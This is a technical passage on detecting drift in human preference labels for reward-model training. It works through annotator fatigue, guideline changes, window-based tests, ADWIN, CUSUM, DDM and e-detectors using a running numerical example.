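*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* analyses CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The paper compares each crowdworker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 people, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. One person who passed nine of the ten checks dropped to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered. Other crowdworkers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the drops.

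These 18 people are 0.7% of the total, and some of their drops may be due to chance. If all 2,571 people had been 95% accurate throughout, chance alone would produce one or two drops of this size, and less accurate people would add more. Even the drops that aren't due to chance are losses of accuracy, since each image has a correct label, and there is no sign that anyone had changed their standard for what counts as a cat.

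In preference data, an annotator who stops paying attention chooses more randomly. In the running example, the reward model's agreement with the company's new labels fell from 70% to 65%. Random choices would agree with the model half the time, so a quarter of all labels would have to be random to cause this fall, which is more than a few exhausted annotators could produce. Fatigue within a session would also recur every week, so it would not explain a change from one week to the next unless the sessions became longer.

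The same paper cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The difference could reflect lower accuracy or a changed standard. Suppose they detected 80% of cancers in the early morning. If they still detected 80% in the late morning, they had become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If they detected about 89%, then under the usual signal detection model they could tell the two apart as well as before, but needed less evidence to call a case suspicious.

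In 2,937,312 screening readings from Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found that readers detected fewer cancers and also raised fewer false alarms later in a batch. The readers had probably become more reluctant to call anything suspicious, which is a change of standard. This change is in the opposite direction to the fall in specificity during the morning.

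Other studies of radiologists have found mixed results on whether time of day matters. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less similar over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant increase in errors during evening or night shifts. A preference dataset would therefore need its own check, such as comparing labels from the start and end of each session.

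### The rater state hypothesis

Stress might affect annotators for longer than a single session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. They call the change in the annotator's condition a "rater state shift". This hypothesis is untested. The paper sets out five predictions and a plan for an audit, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

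An example in the paper shows why a small shift could still matter. Suppose two responses are equally popular under normal conditions, but a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The pooled share choosing it rises from 50% to 53%, and the best-fitting difference between the two scores rises by about 0.12.

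Training the policy can magnify this. With a fixed reward model and an ideal optimiser, the odds of writing the comforting response instead of the other one increase by a factor of exp(0.12/β), where β is the penalty strength in the training objective. That is about 3.3 if β is 0.1. Real training is not ideal, so the actual increase would have to be measured.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to estimate. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured this correlation in preference labelling.

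The most direct of the five predictions is that the preference for validating responses grows as annotators spend more time with distressing content. Only a company with records of what each annotator has seen could test it. The hypothesis would lose support if labels were stable over time once an analyst had accounted for prompt topic, model version and any guideline changes.

### Changed instructions

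Changes to instructions are the best-documented cause of changes in annotators' standards, because developers make them on purpose. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but not in the final evaluations. According to the InstructGPT paper, the instructions also changed during the project as OpenAI gave annotators feedback, corrected confusing passages and better understood what it wanted to measure.

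A change in an annotator's priorities could reverse which response they usually choose. Suppose response A is two points more helpful than response B but two points less truthful. An annotator who gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and truthfulness a weight of 0.5 would choose A 73% of the time. Swapping the weights lowers this to 27%. The annotator follows a different rule after the change but is just as accurate.

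The InstructGPT paper does not report how much the new priorities changed annotators' choices. The documented reversal also happened between training and evaluation, so it would not have mixed two standards within the training labels. The gradual rewording during the project could have mixed standards, but it may have been too minor to matter.

Criteria drift may be one reason developers keep revising their guidelines. The people who write the guidelines also read outputs, and may discover what they want only by reading them. A new guideline is easier to investigate than the other causes because it has a date. The company in the running example could check whether its annotators began to prefer short answers in the week it issued new instructions.

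### Long-run evidence from exam marking

Like companies that collect preference labels, exam boards need judgments from different years to mean the same thing. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes an analysis of three rounds of a school test used in several US states, from 2016 to 2018. The raters scored some responses that experts had already scored, so the researchers could compare the two sets of scores and estimate how strict or lenient the raters were in each round.

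Scoring was relatively stable in mathematics. In English, raters became slightly stricter on short answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect on students' final results was less than one point, on tests whose scales ranged over 432 to 582 points.

This is reassuring for exams, but drift in preference labels need not be small too. A student's result combines many marks, so stricter marking on one part of a test can offset more lenient marking on another. A reward model has no such final total, so a shift that affects only one kind of prompt can still distort the scores for that kind of prompt.

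The study also measured strictness and leniency, which largely cancel in pairwise choices, and not changes in how raters weighed one quality against another.

Expert-scored responses gave the exam researchers a fixed point of comparison, so they could tell whether scores had fallen because raters had become stricter or because students had written worse answers. A company without such responses could have more drift than the exam raters did and be unable to measure it.

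## Comparing windows of old and new labels

A company without expert-scored responses can still compare its new labels with its old ones. Most drift detectors do this by comparing two windows, which are stretches of consecutive data. The older window is called the reference window, and the detector raises an alarm if the newer window differs from it by more than chance would explain. The company in the running example could use two consecutive weeks as its windows, with 2,000 labels in each. Its reward model agreed with 70% of the labels in the first week and 65% in the second.

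### Testing a difference in proportions

The simplest test divides the drop by the size of difference that chance alone typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels, and p is the agreement rate for both weeks combined, 67.5%. The denominator is 1.48 percentage points, so the five-point drop gives a z of about 3.4. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. This calculation treats the labels as independent, which is doubtful when each annotator contributes 50 of them.

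Lu and colleagues describe STEPD, a detector that applies this test to a classifier's error rate. It issues a warning when a difference would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and an alarm when that probability is below 0.3%. The company's drop meets both conditions.

The window sizes common in this field are too small for preference labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compared detectors using windows of 50 items. Its artificial datasets contained no noise, so a change in the underlying rule could produce a large jump in errors. The company's annotators disagree with the reward model on 30% of comparisons even in a normal week. With 50 labels in each window, a five-point drop in agreement gives an expected z of only 0.5.

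A change that affects only some prompts is easier to find by testing those prompts separately. If the company's entire drop in agreement came from a fifth of its prompts, agreement on those would have fallen from 70% to 45%, and a test on them alone would give a z of about 7. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) is about comparing AI models rather than detecting drift, but it also finds that screening prompts in two stages can help when a difference is concentrated in a few types. The company should choose the prompt type using one set of labels and test it on another, because otherwise it may just pick out the largest of many chance differences.

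### Fixed and sliding reference windows

A fixed reference window stays in place, so the company might compare every new week with the first week of the project. A sliding window moves forward with the data, so each week becomes the reference for the next. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds each new week to the reference. To compare agreement rates, the company needs to store only each week's counts of labels and agreements. Tests that examine the responses themselves need the full text of both windows.

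The choice of reference window matters most when drift is slow. If agreement falls steadily from 70% to 65% over 20 weeks, it drops by a quarter of a percentage point each week. Comparing each week with the previous one gives an expected z of about 0.17. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm about 5.3% of the time during this fall, so it would be almost useless. Comparing each week with a fixed reference window measures the total change since that window, so the expected z passes 2 in the twelfth week and reaches 3.4 in the twentieth.

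The table gives the expected z for several comparisons. In the middle column, agreement was 70% for 20 weeks and dropped to 65% in the latest week. In the last column, it has fallen steadily for 20 weeks.

| Comparison | After a sudden fall | After a slow fall |
|---|---|---|
| Latest week with the week before | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| Latest 4 weeks with the 4 before | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Latest 10 weeks with the 10 before | 1.1 | 5.3 |
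| Latest week with a fixed first week | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Latest week with all earlier weeks | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Khan and Sadaoui describe the same trade-off, in which small windows are better for sudden drift but may not capture gradual changes. With two adjacent windows of L weeks each, a slow fall produces a difference proportional to L, while the chance error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, so the expected z grows as L^(3/2). But one week after a sudden fall, a long window still contains mostly labels from before it. With ten-week windows, the company would wait three weeks for the expected z to pass 3.

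One-week sliding windows also offer only one chance to detect a sudden fall, because a week later both windows contain labels from after the change. If the company sets its alarm at STEPD's 0.3% level, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing a five-point fall in that comparison. A fixed reference gives the company a new chance to detect the fall every week.

But if agreement was unusually high in the first week by chance, every later comparison with this fixed reference has the same error. Using the first four weeks as the reference reduces it and raises the expected z from 3.4 to 4.3 at the end of the slow fall. Changes in the prompts and responses also accumulate, so after 20 weeks a difference from the reference may be weak evidence of a change in the annotators. Once the company has accepted a change, such as a new guideline, it needs a new reference window, or the alarms will continue.

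A model can also serve as the reference. Hinder and colleagues note that some detectors store the old data only implicitly, in a model trained on them. The company's reward model is such a reference, because each weekly agreement rate compares new labels with the standard the model learned from the old ones. If the company retrained it every week on all the labels so far, the reference would shift too, and a slow change would be harder to detect.

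Window boundaries should match breaks in the annotation work, such as those between batches. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from one batch to the next but was flat within each batch. A boundary between the batches shows the full increase, while one in the middle of the second batch would mix its first half with the earlier labels and make the increase look smaller.

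### ADWIN

Adaptive windows avoid the need to choose a length in advance. The best-known method is ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed so that users would not have to guess how fast the data might change. It keeps one window of recent values, which for the company would be a 1 for each label the reward model agreed with and a 0 for each of the others. The procedure is as follows:

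1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Consider every way of splitting the window into an older part and a newer part, and calculate the mean of each part.
3. If the two means differ by more than a threshold for any split, raise an alarm and drop the oldest values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no split exceeds the threshold, then wait for the next value.

The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold is

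ε_cut = √((1/(2m)) · ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerated false alarm rate. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average of values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its true mean.

For the company's two weeks, n₀ and n₁ are each 2,000, so m is 1,000 and n is 4,000. With δ = 0.002, the logarithm is ln(8,000,000), or 15.9, and the threshold is √(15.9/2,000), or about 0.089. The observed difference is 0.05, so ADWIN raises no alarm. Khan and Sadaoui describe m as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which would make m 2,000 and the threshold 0.063, still above the observed difference.

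The proportions test found strong evidence in the same labels. ADWIN's threshold corresponds to a z of about 6, partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. ADWIN also checks many splits after every label, and each split is another chance for a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold than the company's single planned comparison.

ADWIN can detect both sudden and gradual drift without a preset window length, but only after a considerable delay. If agreement had been 70% for 20 weeks before falling suddenly to 65%, ADWIN would need about 4,000 labels at the new rate, or just over two weeks, to raise an alarm. If agreement instead fell slowly over the next 20 weeks, the alarm would come in about the sixteenth of those weeks. These figures assume that the observed rates exactly match the true ones.

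Storing a long window and checking every split takes a lot of memory and computation, so Bifet and Gavaldà also give a more efficient version. It summarises the values in groups, with larger groups for older data, so that memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length. The saving matters for a sensor that sends thousands of readings a second, but a company that collects 2,000 labels a week can easily keep them all and is limited mainly by how few labels it has.

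### Comparing whole distributions

An agreement rate measures how often annotators chose the response that the reward model scored higher, but not how far apart the two scores were. The score margin, r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), is positive when the annotator chose the higher-scored response, and its size is the gap between the scores.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the margins in two windows. For every value, it calculates the share of margins below that value in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the running example, the share of margins below zero rose from 30% to 35%, so the largest gap is at least five points. With 2,000 labels in each window, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the proportions test gave, because the largest gap could have occurred at any value, not just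 zero.

The test's advantage is that it can detect changes that don't affect the overall agreement rate. For example, annotators might agree with the reward model more often on easy pairs and less often on close ones, leaving the overall rate the same.

Margins can also reveal virtual drift. The absolute margin depends only on the comparison and the reward model, not on which response won. If absolute margins change while the reward model stays the same, the comparisons must have changed. Pairs with closer scores could alone explain the company's whole drop, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts 70% agreement when two scores differ by 0.85 and 65% when they differ by 0.62.

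The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number at a time. Hinder and colleagues warn that applying it separately to each feature misses a change that affects only the correlations between features. This can easily happen with preference data. If the software shows the two responses in random order, response A is the longer one half the time, and annotators choose A half the time. If annotators switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones, both shares would stay at 50%, and only the correlation between length and choice would change. The company can avoid the problem by recording the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

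Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many features at once. It uses a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two items are. In its squared form,

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If both windows come from the same distribution, new items are about as similar to old items as they are to each other, and the result is close to zero. An analyst can check whether a result is unusually large by comparing it with the results from many random shuffles of the items between the two windows. Hinder and colleagues point out that the items need not be numbers, so a kernel could compare prompts and responses directly. But the result depends heavily on the choice of kernel. A kernel that captures a text's topic but not its length might miss a change in length preference.

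Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. If it does better than chance on data held back from training, the two windows must differ. A detector called D3 works this way, by default with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the only difference is the company's drop in agreement, the best strategy would be to guess "old" whenever the annotator agreed with the reward model and "new" otherwise, which would be right only 52.5% of the time.

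Such a classifier might do far better for a reason unrelated to the annotators' choices. If a new version of the policy begins many answers with the same phrase, the classifier can use that phrase to identify recent comparisons almost perfectly.

### Accounting for changes in the comparisons

All of these tests can respond to virtual drift. Adding the annotator's choice to the data makes MMD and the classifier also sensitive to real drift, but a change in P(x) alone could still produce a positive result. For this reason, *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) treats tests for equal joint distributions as generally unsuitable for checking P(y | x).

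One solution is to train two classifiers to guess the date of a comparison, one with the annotator's choice as an input and one without it. If the choice improves the guesses, similar comparisons are getting different labels at different times, which suggests real drift. Both classifiers need to be good for this to work. For example, a linear classifier that receives length and choice as separate inputs would miss the change in length preference described above.

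Another solution is to reweight the old labels until their mix of comparisons matches the new one. In the earlier example of a coding product, programming questions rose from 10% to 40% of prompts, and the overall share of wins for the shorter answer rose from 43% to 52%. Counting each old programming comparison four times, and each of the others two-thirds of a time, gives a weighted share of 52%, the same as in the new labels, so the change in prompts accounts for the whole increase. Reweighting reduces precision, and 2,000 old labels weighted in this way are about as informative as 1,000 unweighted ones.

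*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) develops a reweighting method and a way to adapt tests from a related problem. Both methods assume that the same kinds of x can occur in each window. Reweighting cannot help if a new policy produces responses unlike any in the old data, because there are no old labels for similar responses to weight.

They also prove that when x is continuous, an analyst has to make some further assumption about the standard, for example that annotators treat similar comparisons similarly. Without one, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible unchanged standard can detect any particular change at most 5% of the time. Roughly speaking, this is because if no comparison ever repeats, a sufficiently complicated fixed standard could have produced any set of labels.

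Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result for pairwise comparisons in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. They study two sets of comparisons among the same items. If each pair is compared at least twice in each set, their test needs essentially no assumptions about the probability of each outcome. They applied it to two seasons of matches in four European football leagues and found no significant change in the teams' relative performance.

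However, if each pair appears at most once in each set, they prove that no test can work reliably without further assumptions. For example, annotators in one dataset might be evenly split on every pair in both periods. In another, they might all agree on every pair, but with their shared favourite picked at random in each period. With only one label per pair in each period, both datasets look the same, because each label is equally likely to favour either response, although standards changed only in the second. Most preference data have even less repetition than one label per pair in each period.

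### One reward model or two

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing assumption, because it lets different comparisons share the same parameters. The company can fit one model to both weeks together and then a separate model to each week. The two separate models always fit at least as well as the pooled one. The likelihood ratio statistic measures the improvement:

Λ = 2(ℓ_old + ℓ_new − ℓ_pooled)

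Each ℓ is a log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that a model assigns to the annotators' choices. If the standard is unchanged and the model is correct, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as each model has parameters.

The simplest version has one parameter, which sets how often annotators choose the response the reward model scores higher. For 70% and 65% agreement, Λ is 11.4, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. This Λ is the square of the earlier z, so the simplest version adds nothing to the proportions test. More parameters allow the weights of accuracy, length and other features to change separately, but they also raise the threshold, which is 31.4 for 20 parameters. If the same change affected only one of the 20, the other 19 would add about 19 to Λ by chance, for a total of about 30, just below the threshold.

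A full reward model can have billions of parameters, so this chi-squared threshold does not apply to it. The company could keep the reward model fixed and refit only a few weights, or compare pooled and separate models on labels that none of them has trained on.

The likelihood ratio test isolates changes in P(y | x) only if the model is right. If annotators like an extra hundred words but are indifferent to any beyond that, a model with a single weight for length will estimate a lower weight when answers get longer. The test may then indicate a change, even though annotators would label every comparison as before.

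*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows an informal version of this comparison. It trained a series of Meta's reward models for AI characters, each on all the labels collected by a certain date, and tested them on four batches. On labels for existing conversations, the September 2024 model scored 0.725 on the September batch but only 0.572 on the October batch. The December model, trained on all four batches, scored between 0.735 and 0.754 on each of them, and did better on the September batch than the September model had. Since one model could fit all four batches, the September model's lower score on the October batch doesn't by itself show a change of standard.

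If annotators had reversed their preferences, the later labels should have worsened predictions for September. The results are more consistent with new kinds of comparison than with a reversed standard. They do not rule out a change in standard, because a large model might infer the period from the style of the responses and learn a different standard for each period.

The table summarises how the tests respond to the two kinds of drift.

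| Test | Virtual drift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions test on agreement | Yes | Yes, unless opposite changes cancel |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on score margins | Yes | Yes, if the margins' distribution changes |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on absolute margins | Yes | No |
| MMD or classifier, without choices | Yes | No |
| MMD or classifier, with choices | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement from giving a classifier the choices | No, if both classifiers are good | Yes |
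| Pooled against separate reward models | No, if the model is correct | Yes, if the model includes the relevant features |

### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed because the drift a detector reports is a product of how someone chose the windows, and not necessarily of the process that generated the data. They illustrate this with a quantity whose average rises in steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the data halfway gives two windows whose averages differ by only about 5. Moving the boundary towards one end makes the average for that end more accurate and the average for the other end less accurate. Finding the best boundary requires already knowing how the data changed.

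They also argue that alarms are usually impossible to verify, because real data rarely come with a record of when drift occurred. Researchers often treat better predictions as evidence that a detector works, but frequent alarms cause frequent retraining, which can improve predictions even if the alarms are wrong.

To test how useful drift detectors are in practice, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared four methods on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. Two were ordinary random forests, a standard kind of classifier, retrained at regular intervals without drift detection. One used all past data and the other only recent data. The other two methods were more sophisticated streaming methods, one of which had built-in drift detectors. When all four updated on the same schedule, the ordinary random forest that used all past data was the most accurate on eight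 streams, and the one that used only recent data was the most accurate on the other three.

The argument about windows is right that a comparison can miss drift. If agreement is 70%, 60%, 60% and 70% in four successive weeks, both halves average 65%, so comparing them detects no change. Hinder and colleagues accept that a poorly placed boundary can hide drift, but cite theoretical work suggesting that this is very unlikely in practice. The choice of windows also affects the size of the difference. In the slow fall, agreement this week is a quarter of a point lower than last week and five points lower than in the first week. The first figure measures weekly change and the second measures total change, so the company should decide which it wants to know before it looks at the results.

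The argument is weaker for false alarms. If nothing has changed, all windows come from the same distribution wherever the boundary is, so choosing the boundary in advance does not make false alarms more common. If the labels are independent, the company's z of 3.4 is still evidence that something changed between the two weeks, but it does not show what changed or exactly when.

Verification is also easier for preference labels than for many other data streams. A company can ask annotators to judge an old comparison again, whereas nobody can go back and measure last month's electricity market.

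The experiments are a good reason to compare any detector with simple retraining. The results may not fully apply to preference data, because none of the 11 streams consisted of human preferences. Gower-Winter and colleagues also judged methods by how well they predicted the next label. A reward model that closely follows the newest labels would do well on that measure even if the annotators had merely become careless. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for drift detectors, but want them to show where and how data have changed, which would help the company more than an alarm alone.

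## Testing continuously as labels arrive

The company will repeat its comparison every week as new labels arrive, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it tests each week's labels for a change from the usual 30% disagreement with the reward model, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

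Checking accumulating data more often makes false alarms more likely. If the company recalculated an ordinary 5% test after every label, using all the labels so far, it would eventually get a false alarm. Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study of "power posing", whose researchers tested about 25 people, then about 10, 7 and 5 more, and checked for an effect along the way. It also cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results.

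One remedy is to divide the 5% among the year's 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each and requires a z of about 3.3. The company's z of 3.4 would still exceed that threshold. But this method requires fixing the number of tests in advance, and its guarantee covers only that year.

### Average run length and detection delay

Detectors for continuous use are usually designed around average run length instead, which is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has an average run length of 20 weeks, compared with 333 weeks at a 0.3% rate.

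A longer run length means a longer detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm. If disagreement suddenly rose from 30% to 35%, the earlier comparison of two weeks would miss the change in the first week about 8% of the time at the 5% level, and about a third of the time at the 0.3% level. Delay can also depend on what happened before the change. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) therefore judge detectors by their worst average delay, which is the average when the timing of the change and the data before it are least favourable.

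A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. A detector that raised one in the first week half the time, and otherwise ran for 665 weeks, would also average 333 weeks. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) excludes such detectors by adding the condition that, for a target run length of γ labels, the chance of a false alarm within the first n labels must be at most n/γ. With a target of 100,000 labels, or 50 weeks, the company would have at most a 2% chance of a false alarm in the first week.

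### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

The statistician Ewan Page published the cumulative sum method, CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + log(P_new(x_n) / P_old(x_n)))

Here x_n is 1 if the annotator disagrees with the reward model on label n and 0 otherwise. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of that outcome before and after the change. For a change in the disagreement rate from 30% to 35%, each disagreement adds log(0.35/0.30), or 0.154, to the sum, and each agreement subtracts 0.074. On average, the sum falls by 0.0056 per label while the rate is 30% and rises by 0.0058 per label once it is 35%.

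By a standard approximation, an alarm threshold of about 6.2 gives an average run length of 100,000 labels and a delay of about 900 labels. When both rates are known, no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. If a vendor delivers labels once a week, the alarm would usually come with the first delivery after the change.

CUSUM's weakness is that it needs an accurate baseline. The company might estimate 30% from 2,000 labels when the true rate is 32%, about two standard errors higher. The sum would then hardly fall between chance rises, and the average run length would drop from 100,000 labels to about 5,500, which is less than three weeks of labels.

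The Page–Hinkley test avoids a preset baseline by comparing each value with the average of all the values so far:

m_n = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ)

The sum runs over all labels up to n, x̄_t is the average up to label t, and δ is a small tolerance. The test raises an alarm when m_n exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a threshold h. To match the CUSUM detector above, δ would be about 0.025 and h about 27.

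This running average makes a change harder to detect after a short stable period, because labels from after the change pull the average upwards. If the change comes after 2,000 stable labels, the average has risen halfway to the new rate after another 2,000. The expected increase in m_n peaks there at about 19, well below the threshold of 27, and then declines, so the test could easily miss the change altogether. After 20,000 stable labels, the average moves much more slowly, and the detection delay is about 1,000 labels.

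### The Drift Detection Method and its variants

Machine learning researchers developed their own detectors to monitor a classifier's errors. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) explain in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that if the data are stable, a model that keeps learning should make fewer errors as it sees more examples, so a clear rise in errors suggests that what it learned is out of date. The main practical obstacle is that these detectors need to know quickly whether each prediction was right. Preference data avoids this obstacle because the label itself provides the answer, and a disagreement between annotator and reward model counts as an error.

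João Gama and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After i labels, it calculates the overall error rate p_i and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from when p_i + s_i was lowest. The method issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

Suppose the company's error rate is 30% for the first 2,000 labels. Then s_min is 0.0102, and the alarm level is 0.30 + 3 × 0.0102, or 33.1%. If the error rate on new labels then rises to 35%, the overall rate rises slowly because it still includes the old labels. After 1,700 more labels, the overall rate is 32.3%, and adding the standard error of 0.8 points brings it to the alarm level.

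After 20,000 stable labels, the alarm level is lower, at 0.310, but the old labels also weigh more heavily in the overall rate, and the alarm comes after about 3,100 new labels. With 100,000 stable labels, it would take about 6,200, because the delay grows roughly with the square root of the stable period. Slow drift takes even longer to detect. If the rate were 30% for 20 weeks and then climbed steadily to 35% over the next 20, the alarm would come in about the twelfth week of the climb. ADWIN, the adaptive window method, would take about 16 weeks. These figures assume that observed rates match the true ones.

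The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the distance between consecutive errors instead of the error rate. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM adds the average distance to twice its standard deviation, then divides this sum by the highest value it has reached. A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning, and one below 0.90 triggers an alarm. They recommend EDDM for gradual changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but warn that EDDM is sensitive to noise.

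The running example shows why EDDM is this sensitive. At a 30% error rate, errors are 3.3 labels apart on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 8.9. After 30 errors, chance typically moves this sum by about a fifth. An early run of labels with few errors can therefore set a record high that EDDM later treats as normal performance, and the return to the true value then looks like drift. Even without such a run, the fixed ratio makes EDDM slow here, because about two-thirds of all the distances would have to come from after the change before it signaled drift.

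An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gradually forgets old labels:

z_n = (1 − λ)·z_{n−1} + λ·x_n

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart raises an alarm when the average, z_n, is too far above the baseline, for example by three standard deviations. The weight λ determines how quickly the average discounts older labels. At λ = 0.2, a common value in factories, z_n is only as precise as an average of nine labels, and a five-point rise is a third of its standard deviation. At λ = 0.001, it is as precise as an average of 2,000 labels, and the chart would detect the rise after about 950 labels, with a false alarm about every 80,000 labels. Like CUSUM, the chart needs an accurate baseline.

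The table compares approximate delays for a sudden rise from 30% to 35%.

| Detector | What it tracks | Delay after 2,000 stable labels | Delay after 20,000 stable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, rates known | Accumulated evidence | 900 | 900 |
| Page–Hinkley | Excess over the running average | Often misses the change | 1,000 |
| DDM | Overall error rate | 1,700 | 3,100 |
| EDDM | Distance between errors | 3,100 | 31,000 |
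| EWMA, λ = 0.001, baseline known | Recent error rate | 950 | 950 |

The detectors have different false alarm rates, so this is not a ranking. DDM and EDDM have no setting for the average run length, so the company would have to measure it on stable data.

### Evidence as winnings

A more recent approach treats a statistical test as a bet. Before each label, someone who doubts that the disagreement rate is still 30% can buy a $1 ticket. The ticket pays $1.167 (0.35/0.30) if the annotator disagrees with the reward model and $0.929 (0.65/0.70) if the annotator agrees. If the rate is still 30%, the average payout is 0.3 × 1.167 + 0.7 × 0.929, or $1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. If the rate has risen to 35%, the bettor makes a small profit on average.

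The bettor starts with $1 and bets the whole total on each label, so each payout multiplies the previous total. After one disagreement and one agreement, the total is $1 × 1.167 × 0.929, or $1.08. After a week with 700 disagreements in 2,000 labels, it is about $105,000. The winnings measure the evidence against the 30% rate, since a profit this large would be very unlikely in a fair game.

The company can check the total after every label without inflating the false alarm rate. Suppose the bettor plans to quit on reaching $20. If the game is fair, no plan for quitting can raise the expected final total above the original $1. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, this plan would raise it above $1. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game goes on. A running total with this property is called an e-process. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm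 rate at one planned moment, whereas the 5% limit here covers all the checks together.

The labels can depend on each other as long as the chance of disagreement on the next label, given all the earlier ones, never exceeds 30%. Preference data can violate this condition even when standards are stable. If one annotator disagrees with the reward model 40% of the time and submits 50 labels in a row, the first few already suggest that the next one has more than a 30% chance of being a disagreement, so the bettor could profit.

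### E-detectors

A single bet detects early changes well but later ones poorly. After one week at exactly 30% disagreement, the bettor's dollar has shrunk to about a thousandth of a cent. A following week at 35% would multiply that by 105,000, bringing it to only $1.36.

Shin and colleagues solve this problem with e-detectors, which start a new bet at every label. The bet that begins just after the change has lost nothing to the stable period. One version adds up all the bets:

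M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

L_n is the payout per dollar on label n, and the 1 is the new bettor's stake. The detector raises an alarm when M_n reaches a chosen threshold, such as $100,000. In a fair game, the bettors' expected total at the alarm is at most the expected amount they have staked, which is $1 per label. Since the total at the alarm is at least $100,000, the average run length is at least 100,000 labels.

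This sum is the Shiryaev–Roberts version. The CUSUM version tracks only the most successful bet, so it reaches the same threshold later. By the same kind of approximation as before, the sum would detect the company's change after about 1,000 labels and the CUSUM version after about 1,800. A CUSUM detector with a threshold tuned to the known 30% rate needs about 900, so the guarantee delays the sum's detection by about 100 labels. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the CUSUM version when too little is known about the stable data to set a lower threshold.

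Detection takes longer when the company doesn't know the new rate. The company could divide each stake among ten bets on different new rates. If one of them is 35%, that bet starts with a tenth of the money and needs at most about 400 extra labels to make up for it. Protecting against a slightly wrong baseline adds more delay. If the company wants the guarantee to hold for any disagreement rate up to 32%, the delay rises from about 1,000 labels to about 2,300.

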